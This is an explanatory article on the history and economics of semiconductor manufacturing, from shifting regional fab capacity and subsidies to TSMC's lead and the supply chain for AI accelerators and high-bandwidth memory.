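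China's growth in capacity did little to close its technical gap with the leading producers. Varas and colleagues found that Chinese producers typically reached a new node about four years after the leaders, and started making 14 nm chips only at the end of 2019. ITIF (2024), an American think tank, estimated that SMIC, China's largest foundry, was about five years behind TSMC. By then, American export controls were part of the reason for the gap.

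### Capacity shares from 1990 to 2022

SIA and BCG publish the most widely quoted series on where the world's fabs are. The 2024 edition has these shares of capacity, in percent:

| Fabs located in | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37 | 19 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Europe | 44 | 25 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Japan | 19 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| South Korea | 0 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 17 |
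| Taiwan | 0 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 18 |
| China | 0 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 24 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Some columns add up to 101 because of rounding.

American capacity grew over this period, but more slowly than the world's. Varas and colleagues put its growth at 7.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2020, compared with 11.4 percent worldwide. Over thirty years, that is roughly an eightfold increase in the United States and a 25-fold increase worldwide. They found no large wave of American plant closures like those in several other industries, but new fabs were mostly built elsewhere.

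Some reposts of the chart give the United States a 44 percent share in 1990, but in the original that is Europe's share and the American share is 37 percent. The Semiconductor Industry Association's leaflet *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020) labels the 37 percent as a share of 300 mm capacity, which can't be right because 300 mm fabs only entered production around 2000. The 2024 chart converts other wafer sizes into 300 mm equivalents, so a similar conversion may have caused the mislabeling.

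A bigger problem is that SIA counts only capacity for wafers of 200 mm or larger. In 1990 wafers that large were new, and most of the world's chips still came from smaller ones. This is why the 1990 column shows zero capacity in South Korea, where Samsung was already a large producer, and only 19 percent in Japan, whose companies had about half of world sales. The column covers a small number of new fabs, so a few plants in Europe could have a large effect on its percentages.

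Intel's chief executive Pat Gelsinger cited Europe's 44 percent share while seeking European subsidies. In *Europe's glorious semiconductor past doesn't exist*, Van Gerven traces the number to the SIA-BCG study and concludes that the terrible decline it implies never happened. Other figures support this conclusion. An OECD report cited by Phenomenal World (2023) gave Western Europe 17 percent of world production in 1982. Statista's *Global semiconductor wafer fabrication capacity by type and location* puts the United States and Europe together at 36 percent of capacity in 1995, and at more than 80 percent in 1990 when counting only wafers of 200 mm and larger.

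The American 37 percent has the same defect, though the decline since then is real. In a separate count by the European Semiconductor Industry Association (ESIA), which appears to include smaller wafers, the American share of capacity fell from 26.1 percent in 1995 to 12.6 percent in 2015, according to Evertiq's *Trends in worldwide semiconductor production capacity*. Japan's share fell from 40.2 to 18.5 percent. The SIA table does not show this drop because so many older Japanese fabs used wafers too small to qualify. Taiwan is already ahead of Japan in the table's 2000 column, but in figures from the market research firm IC Insights it passed Japan only in 2011, according to Semiconductor Digest.

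### Why the counts disagree

By 2020, most production had moved to 200 mm and 300 mm wafers, and the counts of capacity differ less. The table below compares them with each region's share of value added. The value-added shares come from *Production Patterns of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries*, by the US National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The ESIA figures come from eeNews Europe's *Europe headed towards 5% share of global chip production*. All shares are percentages for 2020.

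| Region | Capacity (SIA) | Capacity (ESIA) | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 10.4 | 17.7 |
| Europe | 7 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Japan | 18 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| South Korea | 18 | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Taiwan | 19 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| China | 18 | 23.4 | 28.3 |

The two capacity counts agree on Europe but differ by more than five percentage points on China. A third count, by IC Insights, put China at 15.3 percent at the end of 2020, but it covers only integrated circuits and leaves out power devices and sensors. China makes a lot of power devices. In the OECD's 2025 data, its capacity for power chips and other single-component chips was more than two and a half times Taiwan's. SIA includes such chips but excludes the smaller wafers on which fabs still make many of them, so it makes sense that its figure for China falls between the other two.

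SIA's 2020 edition estimated China's share for that year at 15 percent, Taiwan's at 22, South Korea's at 21 and Japan's at 15. Its 2024 edition revised each of these figures by three points, so a difference of two or three points between countries, or between nearby years, means very little.

Value added measures production in money instead of wafers. Japan had 18 percent of capacity but only 5.9 percent of value added, as one would expect if its fabs mostly made cheaper chips. Shares of value added also changed faster than shares of capacity. Between 2002 and 2022, the American share fell from 31.0 to 16.5 percent, Japan's from 22.3 to 4.1, and the European Union's from 11.0 to 3.7. China's rose from 9.4 to 30.1 percent, Taiwan's from 9.6 to 21.6, and South Korea's from 4.4 to 11.8.

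China's 30 percent is high for a country that specialized in older nodes. The statistical category includes circuit boards and other electronic components as well as chips, which probably inflates China's share because it assembles so much of the world's electronics. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2024) first estimated the 2022 shares at 19 percent for Taiwan and 18 percent for the United States, but later revised its figures, widening the gap.

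The category also covers manufacturing, so it may miss much of what fabless companies earn from design. SIA's estimate of value added for the same year, 2022, includes design, software and equipment, and credits these to the country where the company is headquartered. By that estimate, the American share was 38 percent.

### American sales and American fabs

The American share of chip sales hit bottom in 1988. By 1995 it was above 43 percent, compared with 37 percent for Japan, according to Sematech figures reproduced in *Who's Up in the Chip Wars?* (Mehuron, 1996), which covered only chips that companies sold to others. According to SIA, the American share returned to 50 percent in 1997, and it has stayed near that level since. But the American share of manufacturing capacity fell by almost half between 2000 and 2022.

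Production moved abroad partly because American companies went fabless and had TSMC make their chips, and partly because those that kept their fabs built many of them overseas. At the end of 2022, American-owned fabs had a capacity of 4.6 million wafers a month, of which only 2.0 million was in the United States, according to Knometa figures published in SEMI's *More than half of American-owned IC fab capacity exists overseas*. Singapore had 22 percent of the American-owned total, Taiwan 12 percent and Japan 10 percent.

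A year earlier, world capacity for integrated circuits was 21.6 million wafers a month. American companies therefore owned about a fifth of world capacity, and their fabs in the United States made up about 9 percent. Even if all their fabs had been in the United States, the American share of capacity would have been far below their half of world sales. The remaining gap between their shares of capacity and sales comes from their use of foundries and from the higher price of advanced chips.

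Varas and colleagues found that foundries had 38 percent of world capacity in 2020, and that only 7 percent of foundry capacity was in the United States, compared with 14 percent of the capacity of companies that made their own chips. By this arithmetic, foundries lowered the overall American share by only two or three points. This probably understates their effect, because without foundries some fabless companies might have built fabs, and some of those might have been in the United States.

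Japanese companies' share of world integrated circuit sales fell from almost half in 1990 to 6 percent in 2021, van Gerven reports, yet Japan still had 17 or 18 percent of the world's capacity. Foreign companies now own some of Japan's fabs, and Micron is among the five largest fab operators there.

### Europe leaves the leading edge

Europe lost ground in production. Statista's and ESIA's figures together imply that it had about 10 percent of capacity in 1995, and ESIA puts its share at 9.4 percent in 2015 and 7.2 percent in 2020. How much Europe lost in sales depends on which chips are counted. European companies' share of integrated circuit sales fell from 9 percent in 1990 to 6 percent in 2021, while the German think tank interface puts the European Union's share of the whole chip market at around 10 percent for three decades. These figures can both be true because European companies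 are strong in power devices and sensors, many of which are not integrated circuits.

Siemens spun off its chip business as Infineon in 1999, and Philips sold most of its own, now called NXP, in 2006. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics concentrated on chips for cars and industrial machinery. These chips stay on sale for many years and rarely need the newest node, so the companies could avoid the cost of developing one and buy any advanced chips they needed from foundries. Philips had begun relying on outside fabs early, in partnership with TSMC.

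This was a reasonable choice for the companies and kept them profitable, but it left Europe with fabs whose wafers sell for relatively little. According to eeNews Europe, the region's share of production would be much lower by value than by volume. By 2020, the most advanced fabs in Europe were Intel's in Ireland.

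## 2000 to 2020: why advanced production narrowed to a few places

Around 2001, more than twenty companies could make logic chips at the 130 nm node, then the most advanced. When 5 nm chips entered volume production in 2020, only TSMC and Samsung could make them.

| Process node | In volume production from about | Companies running the node in their own fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | more than 20 |
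| 45/40 nm | 2007 | about a dozen |
| 32/28 nm | 2010 | fewer than ten |
| 16/14 nm | 2014 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC |
| 10/7 nm | 2016 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| 5 nm | 2020 | TSMC, Samsung |

The counts for the older nodes are approximate, because some companies shared a process and node names differ between companies. Each row also includes latecomers, such as SMIC at 14 nm.

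Most of the companies that dropped out stayed in business, keeping their older fabs and paying foundries to make their newest designs. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to stop developing its own digital processes after 45 nm. AMD spun off its fabs as GlobalFoundries in 2009, and Fujitsu, Toshiba and Renesas turned to foundries for advanced logic at around the same time. In 2015, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its chip factories.

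During these years, fabs of all kinds were moving to East Asia, and fewer companies remained at the leading edge. These were separate changes, and a cause that explains one well can explain the other badly.

### The cost of a fab in different countries

In 2020, Varas and colleagues estimated what new fabs would cost over ten years. A logic fab processing 35,000 wafers a month at 5 nm would employ about 3,000 people and cost roughly $20 billion to build and equip. With ten years of wages, power, materials and taxes included, an advanced logic or memory fab would cost $30 billion to $40 billion in total before government support. After support, a fab in the United States would cost about 30 percent more than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37 to 50 percent more than one in China.

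They attributed 40 to 70 percent of the gap directly to government incentives, 15 to 40 percent to labor and utilities, and 15 to 20 percent to the cost of building and equipping the fab. By these estimates, an American fab with Taiwan's incentives would still have cost about 9 to 18 percent more than a Taiwanese one.

SIA (2020) went further in its own summary of the study, saying that the American share of manufacturing had fallen "due to lack of govt. incentives". The study only weakly supports that claim, because it compares fabs that companies might build in the 2020s and has no comparable costs for 1990 or 2000, when the American share was falling fastest. SIA was also asking Congress for subsidies at the time.

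In 2026, the McKinsey Global Institute compared levelized cost, the average cost of a wafer over the life of a fab, for a plant that processes 400,000 wafers a year at 28 nm. In Taiwan, equipment makes up about 35 percent of that cost and materials 25 percent. Utilities and construction account for 10 to 15 percent each, and labor for less than 10 percent.

Equipment and materials cost about the same everywhere because a small group of suppliers sells them worldwide, so the cost differences between countries come from smaller items. Labor explains about half of the gap between Taiwan and the United States, mostly because American wages are higher. Construction explains 30 to 40 percent of the gap between Asia and the West. Excluding equipment, a fab costs at least twice as much to build in the United States or Europe as in Taiwan. American and European fabs also take longer to start production,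 typically 24 months instead of 12 to 16.

McKinsey attributes the cost gap to wages and construction and SIA attributes it to incentives, but their findings are compatible. McKinsey left incentives out of its main calculation because they vary widely from project to project. When it included a subsidy of about half the investment in a German fab, the estimated cost of a wafer fell from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the Taiwanese level. In both studies, Western fabs cost more to build and staff, and a large enough subsidy can cancel most of the difference.

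Neither finding explains the leading edge very well. Varas and colleagues estimate that Taiwan had 47 percent of capacity at 10 nm and below and the United States had 28 percent. The American capacity was all Intel's, since no other company ran such a node in the United States. Across all nodes, the American share was only 12 percent. If high American costs had been the main obstacle, the American share should have been lower at the leading edge than overall.

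### Keeping a fab full

The fixed cost of a fab matters more at the leading edge than the country it stands in. Suppose a company spends $20 billion on a fab, writes it off over five years and processes 40,000 wafers a month. The depreciation per wafer, in dollars, is

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000{,}000}{5 \times 12 \times 40{,}000} \approx 8{,}300$$

If orders fill only half the fab, the company spreads the same $20 billion over half as many wafers, and depreciation doubles to about $16,700 a wafer. The 65 nm analog fab that Varas and colleagues described also processes 40,000 wafers a month but costs about $5 billion. Its depreciation is about $2,100 a wafer when full, so unused capacity there is much less costly.

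A company that fills 80 percent of its fab has 25 percent more depreciation per wafer than one that fills all of it. That difference is nearly as large as the ten-year cost gap between the United States and Taiwan, so a full fab in an expensive country could compete with a partly empty one in a lower-cost country.

A fab needs many customers to fill its capacity. About 600 chips of 100 square millimeters, roughly the size of a phone processor, fit on a 300 mm wafer. A fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month therefore makes nearly 290 million chips a year, including faulty ones. Few companies sell that many advanced chips of their own, but a foundry can combine orders from many companies.

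The company must also pay to develop the process, and that cost hardly depends on how many wafers it later sells. If a node cost $3 billion to develop, spreading that over five years of production would add $1,250 to each wafer for a company with one such fab, but only $250 for a company with five.

This fits the departures well. Most of the companies that left had too few chips of their own to fill a new fab at each node, and they could keep running their old ones profitably. Some first tried to share the expense. IBM, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and others developed several nodes together, which postponed the problem, but each company still had to pay for its own fabs.

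Scale explains the small number of advanced chipmakers better than it explains their locations. Intel, for example, sold enough of its own processors to fill large fabs in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel.

### Learning by doing

The learning curve protects a leader less when companies can learn from each other's production as well as their own. An early lead would be very hard to overcome if each company could learn only from its own production, but new competitors would keep arriving if know-how were easy to pick up from other companies.

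Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested this on DRAM. They used Dataquest's quarterly figures on prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992, covering 32 companies and seven generations of chips, from 4K to 16M. They had no cost data, so they inferred each company's costs from prices and market shares, assuming that each company chose its output to maximize profit given its competitors' output.

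On average, costs fell by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubled. Estimates for individual generations ranged from 10 to 27 percent. The industry usually quoted 28 percent, a figure that Irwin and Klenow traced to simple averages of prices and output from 1964 to 1975. Most of the saving comes from higher yield. As much as 90 percent of a new chip's output can be faulty at first, but that share can later fall below 10 percent.

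To find out who learns from whom, they defined a company's experience as

$$E = Q_i + \alpha\,(Q_c - Q_i) + \gamma\,(Q_w - Q_c)$$

where $Q_i$ is everything the company has produced so far, $Q_c$ is the total for all companies in its country, and $Q_w$ is the world total. If α and γ are both zero, a company learns only from its own production. If both are one, it learns as much from a competitor's chip as from its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ. So a company learned about three times as much from one of its own chips as from someone else's, and it made no clear difference whether the other company was in the same country.

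For example, suppose one company has made 10 million chips and the rest of the world 40 million. With both weights at 0.3, the company's experience is equivalent to making 22 million chips, with more than half of it coming from other companies. A newcomer that has made nothing starts with the equivalent of 15 million. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the newcomer's costs are only about 13 percent higher than the first company's, which is a real handicap but one that a company with patient lenders can survive.

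Irwin and Klenow also found that Japanese companies learned no faster than others, contrary to a common American belief. Experience with one generation of DRAM helped little with the next; the effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. This counts against the idea that a country could use subsidies to take the lead in one generation and then keep it. Irwin and Klenow also noted that knowledge crosses borders, so subsidizing domestic chipmakers helps their foreign competitors learn too.

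These results may not apply to logic chips. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundry wafers with a similar model and 17,089 survey responses from chip buyers between 2004 and 2019. They estimated a learning rate of about 22 percent. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they found that experience at one node lowered a foundry's costs at other nodes too, which would help established foundries stay ahead. Knowledge also crossed borders, though a foundry learned about seven times as much from making a wafer itself as from a wafer made abroad.

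The 22 percent estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When Goldberg and colleagues allowed a foundry to learn only from its own production at the same node, the rate dropped to 4.5 percent. Chinese foundries entered the 90 nm market at much lower prices than Taiwanese and Japanese ones had, and the higher estimate relies partly on treating some of that difference as knowledge gained from the earlier producers. The data identify only each foundry's country, so the model treats each country as one company. For DRAM, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies that make several products at once.

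Still, the pattern is plausible for the period. A follower can learn from the leader's output only after the leader has produced it, and by then prices have fallen. McKinsey similarly points out that the first producers sell at high prices while a node is new, then keep selling from the same fabs when most of the equipment is already written off. A new 28 nm fab has to compete with these established fabs. Following therefore became a poor way to pay for the next node, even though it was technically easier than being first.

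TSMC seems to have kept its prices lower to gain experience that would reduce its later costs. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese foundries would have charged about 9 percent more if they had ignored these future savings, compared with about 2 percent more for Japanese foundries.

### Suppliers and engineers close to the fab

A $20 billion fab written off over five years loses about $11 million of its value every day, even when idle. Faster repairs are therefore one reason to build near other fabs. A wafer passes through the same kinds of machines dozens of times, so one broken machine can hold up much of the line. If the machine's manufacturer has engineers and spare parts nearby, it can often fix the fault the same day. A lone fab may have to wait for someone to fly in, or keep its own stock of expensive parts.

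Process changes are also faster. When a fab wants to try a purer cleaning chemical, the supplier makes a sample, the fab runs test wafers, both companies study the defects, and the supplier adjusts the recipe. They may need many rounds. If each round takes a week in Taiwan and three weeks elsewhere, the Taiwanese fab reaches a good yield months earlier, while prices for the new chips are still high.

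Engineers also move between fabs, equipment suppliers and materials companies within a cluster, which McKinsey credits with spreading good practice. The firm estimates that Taiwanese fab workers produce roughly 30 percent more per hour than those in mainland China, which more than makes up for their slightly higher pay. Taiwan's government supported this clustering by reserving space for suppliers in the science parks where it offered companies land, water and electricity.

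Chipmakers themselves value regional clusters. Varas and colleagues found that closeness to existing operations and suppliers was among the most important criteria for choosing a site, although only six companies answered their survey. When reporters asked TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, about rival clusters in Arizona and South Korea, he called Taiwan's supply chain unmatched (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). Wei has an interest in saying so, but he can also compare TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and Arizona.

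Irwin and Klenow did not find that companies learned more from producers in their own country than from foreign ones, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge spread mainly through local contacts. However, their data are on countries, and American DRAM makers in Texas and Idaho were far apart. The result also doesn't cover repairs and spare parts, where distance matters more obviously.

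Clusters of suppliers better explain why Taiwan kept its lead in advanced production than how it gained that lead, because suppliers often arrive after the fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association, for example, expects materials companies to follow new fabs to the United States and Europe. The United States also had its own clusters in Oregon, Arizona and Texas, which Intel used to stay at the leading edge for decades.

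### How much governments paid

Every major chip-producing economy has subsidized its industry, but estimates of the amounts differ widely. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019) examined 21 large chip companies and found that governments gave them more than $50 billion between 2014 and 2018. All 21 received support for research or investment. The report also found that cheap government loans and equity were particularly large and were concentrated in one jurisdiction.

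That jurisdiction was China. Sauvage and Steidl (2022) explain that the OECD counts finance as a subsidy when a company borrows at better than market rates or when a state investor accepts a lower return than a private one would. TechNode (2019) reported that Samsung and Intel received about as much support as some Chinese companies, but much less relative to their revenues. In a newer OECD database, which covers 15 industries from 2005 to 2024, Chinese companies received three to eight times as much support as companies based in OECD countries. Institut Montaigne cites estimates that the Chinese government spent €87 billion to €140 billion on chips between 2014 and 2024.

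Goldberg and colleagues question whether China was unusual. They object that the OECD judged state investments year by year, although a new fab can lose money for years before it pays off. They also object that it judged each company separately, although an investor may expect a few big successes to cover many failures. In their own count of government programs from 2010 to 2022, South Korea spent $51 for every $1,000 of a year's GDP and China $42. But nearly all of the Korean figure comes from a $72 billion package announced in 2021, which can't explain anything that happened before 2020.

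They also tried to estimate subsidies indirectly. Their model compares foundries' production costs after allowing for wages, experience and wafer type, and treats any remaining difference between countries as a subsidy. The table below compares these results with the incentives that Varas and colleagues estimated for a new fab.

| Fab located in | Incentives for a new fab, 2020, as a share of its ten-year cost (Varas and colleagues) | Unexplained cost advantage over Taiwan, 2004–2019 (Goldberg and colleagues) |
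|---|---|---|
| United States | 10–15% | 4.3% |
| Japan | about 15% | 6.8% |
| South Korea | 25–30% | 6.6% |
| Taiwan | 25–30% | 0 (the benchmark) |
| Singapore | 25–30% | 6.2% |
| China | 30–40% | 6.3% |

The two columns differ most on Taiwan, which has generous incentives in the first and the smallest subsidies in the second. This is partly because they measure different things. Varas and colleagues included tax breaks and help with land, buildings and equipment. Goldberg and colleagues' model captures only what makes an additional wafer cheaper to produce, so it would mostly miss a grant toward a new building. It would also count any other unexplained cost difference as a subsidy. Goldberg and colleagues found no programs in Taiwan when they counted them, but they included only new announcements, which leaves out tax breaks that had been in force for years. The OECD did identify Taiwan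 as a major source of support.

### Did subsidies cause the shift?

The case that government support helped build national chip industries is strongest for the early years. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan the state helped to bring that technology in. South Korea's government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. In Taiwan, public laboratories took on the initial risk. Even the American industry relied on military orders as it grew.

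Government support also became less important as these industries matured, and private companies took over most of the decisions. By the time TSMC was developing 7 nm and 5 nm, it could pay for new fabs out of its own profits. Taiwan's incentives probably still affected where it built them, but South Korea, Singapore and China offered similar or better terms.

China is the best test of whether subsidies alone can bring advanced production to a country. Varas and colleagues estimate that it offered the largest incentives, and it gained more capacity than any other country between 2000 and 2020 (see the capacity table), yet it did not reach the leading edge. ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021) argues that without massive state intervention, Chinese companies would probably not have had even their 2019 shares of sales, which were 9 percent in logic and 5 percent in discrete semiconductors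 (single-component chips). If that is right, subsidies gave Chinese companies a share of the market but not leading-edge production.

Goldberg and colleagues think access to foreign technology made the difference. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies, and American companies were willing to license technology to them. China repeatedly failed to attract the foreign partners it wanted, partly because until the 2010s its home market for chips was too small to give it much bargaining power.

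Subsidies therefore help explain why fabs in general moved to East Asia and why Taiwan and South Korea developed chip industries. They do much less to explain why only three companies were left at 7 nm, because governments had also supported most of the companies that gave up.

### EUV and the last departures

The last companies to drop out did so while the industry was preparing for EUV lithography. Older machines print with ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. To make patterns much finer than that, a fab has to split one layer across several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before.

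EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so a single exposure can replace three or four at longer wavelengths. It is hard to work with because air and glass absorb it. ASML's machines produce the light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, and they guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. The technology arrived more than a decade later than the industry had hoped.

In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung together promised ASML €1.38 billion for research, mostly on EUV and larger wafers, and bought shares in the company. The same three companies were later the only ones left at 7 nm. They were the ones that expected to be able to afford the machines, though they did not get exclusive rights to them.

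ASML sold 31 EUV machines in 2020 for about €4.5 billion, or roughly €145 million each. A fab that needed 15 would have spent more than €2 billion on them alone. It would also have needed several years of practice with masks, light-sensitive chemicals and inspection methods that worked differently from the old ones. A company had to pay for most of this before it sold any chips.

Fewer companies could justify buying ASML's EUV machines than earlier equipment, and those that bought early also gained experience that ASML could not sell to others. Buying the newest machines might therefore not be enough to keep up, even though Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* describes progress in processors as the repeated adoption of better equipment from outside suppliers.

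GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm production in August 2018. It had begun installing EUV machines in New York State and its 7 nm process was well advanced, but it did not expect enough orders to pay for the fab capacity. AMD, its largest customer, moved its 7 nm processors to TSMC. UMC announced in the same month that it would concentrate on older nodes. Both companies stayed or became profitable by selling chips that did not need the newest technology.

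### How Intel fell behind

Intel had the money, customers and government support it needed. It brought 14 nm chips to market in 2014, ahead of TSMC and Samsung, and planned to follow with 10 nm about two years later. But it postponed 10 nm several times and shipped it in volume only in 2019.

Intel planned to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, instead of the usual doubling. EUV was not ready, so some layers needed four or more exposures. At the same time, Intel introduced new metals and a new layout for the transistors' contacts, which made it harder to find out what was causing the low yields.

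TSMC moved in smaller steps. It started volume production at 10 nm around the beginning of 2017 and at 7 nm in 2018. Node names are not comparable between companies, and TSMC's 7 nm chips were about as dense as Intel's 10 nm chips. TSMC had therefore caught up with Intel and reached volume production at this density first.

TSMC gained its lead without EUV, which later widened it. Its first 7 nm process still relied on multiple patterning with the older machines. TSMC added EUV for a few layers in 2019, on a process that already worked, and used it more widely at 5 nm in 2020. Samsung used EUV from the start at 7 nm. Intel, which had given ASML the most money in 2012, did not use EUV in volume production until 2023.

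Scale and learning probably helped TSMC too. Its customers included Apple and most other designers of phone processors, and phones far outsold the personal computers that used Intel's chips. Each new node therefore began with large orders, which gave TSMC's engineers many wafers to learn from. Intel made advanced chips almost entirely for itself, so it had no outside customers' designs to learn from when its 10 nm process failed. It kept selling improved versions of its 14 nm chips instead. This explanation is hard to test because Intel was the only company of its kind left, and bad engineering decisions could also explain its delays.

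In July 2020, Intel announced that its 7 nm process was about a year behind schedule as well, and that it might use other companies' fabs for some of its products. Four months later, Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Mac computers with chips of its own design, which TSMC made at 5 nm.

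## 2012 to 2024: how AI chips came to depend on Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC was already making most of the chips for training AI models when Intel's delays became public in 2020. It got this business by making graphics chips for video games.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip for drawing game scenes. It does this by calculating the colors of millions of pixels many times a second, so it has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. A general-purpose processor (CPU) has fewer, more complex cores, which are better at tasks where each step depends on the last. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. The product of two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications and doesn't depend on the other entries, so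 a GPU can calculate thousands of entries at once.

Nvidia released CUDA, software for using its GPUs for work other than graphics, in 2007. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used CUDA to train a neural network on 1.2 million photographs. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580 gaming card, so they split it between two. Training took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest, the correct label was missing from their program's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

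GPUs also greatly reduced the number of machines needed to train a large network. In 2012, a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. A year later, researchers at Stanford trained one of that size on three machines with GPUs. AI researchers soon switched to Nvidia's cards and so came to rely on its foundry, TSMC, which had made the GTX 580's processor at 40 nm.

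### Four designers, one foundry

Nvidia has worked with TSMC since 1998, according to Nvidia's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026). In it, Deb Shoquist, who runs Nvidia's operations, recalls that Nvidia was small then and that choosing a supplier mostly meant finding the best technology for a planned product. In 2020, Nvidia had Samsung make most of its new gaming GPUs at 8 nm, but had TSMC make the A100, its data center accelerator, at 7 nm.

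The size of accelerators is a good reason to be careful about the foundry. In a simple model, the fraction of chips without a defect is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90 percent of phone processors with an area of 1 square centimeter have no defect, but only 45 percent of accelerator chips with an area of 8. If a second foundry has twice as many defects, the phone processor's yield falls to 82 percent and the accelerator's to 20. Designers reduce the loss by switching off faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest, but a small difference in manufacturing quality still costs an accelerator company much more than a phone company.

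Google's engineers estimated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need twice as much computing capacity, so it designed its own accelerator, the TPU, and began using it in 2015. That year, Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs, which it later used to develop its Trainium accelerators. Neither company had ever owned a fab. Google also hires Broadcom, and Amazon hires Marvell and Alchip, to help turn their designs into chips a foundry can make. AMD already bought its graphics chips from TSMC and moved its newest processors there when GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm.

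In 2024 and 2025, the leading AI accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all had processors made on TSMC's 3 nm or 5 nm family of nodes, according to *AI chip components documentation* by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much of the world's advanced chip production went to the four companies. Even Intel relied on TSMC. In 2019 it bought Habana Labs, whose Gaudi accelerators TSMC made, and it kept production there for the next two generations.

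### The processor

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a server rack with 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 CPUs, is a current example of how the parts fit together. Nvidia began shipping it in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Each Rubin accelerator has two large processor dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and eight stacks of HBM.

Nvidia does much of the design work in the United States, and TSMC makes the rack's main chips at 3 nm and 5 nm, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI assumes that a 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000. About 65 dies of Rubin's size fit on a wafer, so if half of them work, the two dies in each Rubin accelerator cost about $1,250. Nvidia's accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

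Samsung and Intel are the only realistic alternatives for chips this advanced. Their design rules and transistors differ from TSMC's, so Nvidia would have to redesign and retest the processor, which usually takes more than a year. Samsung has won some contracts for such chips, including one in 2025 for a future Tesla AI chip. TSMC can also move production to its own fabs outside Taiwan. It began making Nvidia's previous-generation Blackwell processors in Arizona in 2025, but still sent them to Taiwan for packaging.

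### How high-bandwidth memory works

A processor is only useful if data reaches it fast enough. During training, it can use each number it fetches for many multiplications. When a chatbot replies to a single user, the processor uses each of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) about once per token, which is a word or part of a word, then has to fetch them again for the next token. Serving many users at once helps because the processor can use each weight it fetches for all of them, but memory speed often still limits performance.

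HBM is DRAM built for speed. The memory maker makes vertical holes in each DRAM die and fills them with metal. It then grinds the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair, and stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies. Solder bumps connect each die to the next, so signals run straight through the stack. SK Hynix melts the bumps together and then fills the gaps with liquid resin, while Samsung and Micron press the dies together with a film in between. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks work, compared with 85 percent of 16-layer stacks.

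The base die at the bottom of each memory stack passes data between the stack and the processor. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the current generation, in its own foundry at 4 nm, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so a Korean memory stack may contain a Taiwanese chip before it reaches Taiwan.

HBM gets most of its speed from the number of its connections. An ordinary graphics memory chip sends data over 32 wires. A stack of HBM3E, the previous generation, uses 1,024, and HBM4 uses 2,048. 박 gives top speeds of 9.6 gigabits per second for each HBM3E wire and 11.7 as the standard speed for Samsung's HBM4. There are eight bits in a byte, so in gigabytes per second, one stack can transfer

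$$\text{HBM3E: } \frac{1{,}024 \times 9.6}{8} \approx 1{,}230 \qquad \text{HBM4: } \frac{2{,}048 \times 11.7}{8} \approx 3{,}000$$

Eight HBM4 stacks at this speed could read a model with 200 billion one-byte weights in about 8 milliseconds. If the model uses all its weights for every token, each user could get at most about 120 tokens per second. With HBM3E, the limit would be about 50, however fast the processor was.

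SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM mainly in South Korea. Micron is American, but its HBM comes mostly from Taiwan and Japan. The market research firm Counterpoint put SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue at 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33 percent and Micron's at 18 percent (figures are rounded).

An accelerator company can switch between the three suppliers, but only after testing and approving each one's stacks for its product. Even the market leader can face delays in approval. The research firm TrendForce reported in June 2026 that signal problems had delayed approval of SK Hynix's HBM4 (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*). Volume production slipped to the third quarter, and SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM.

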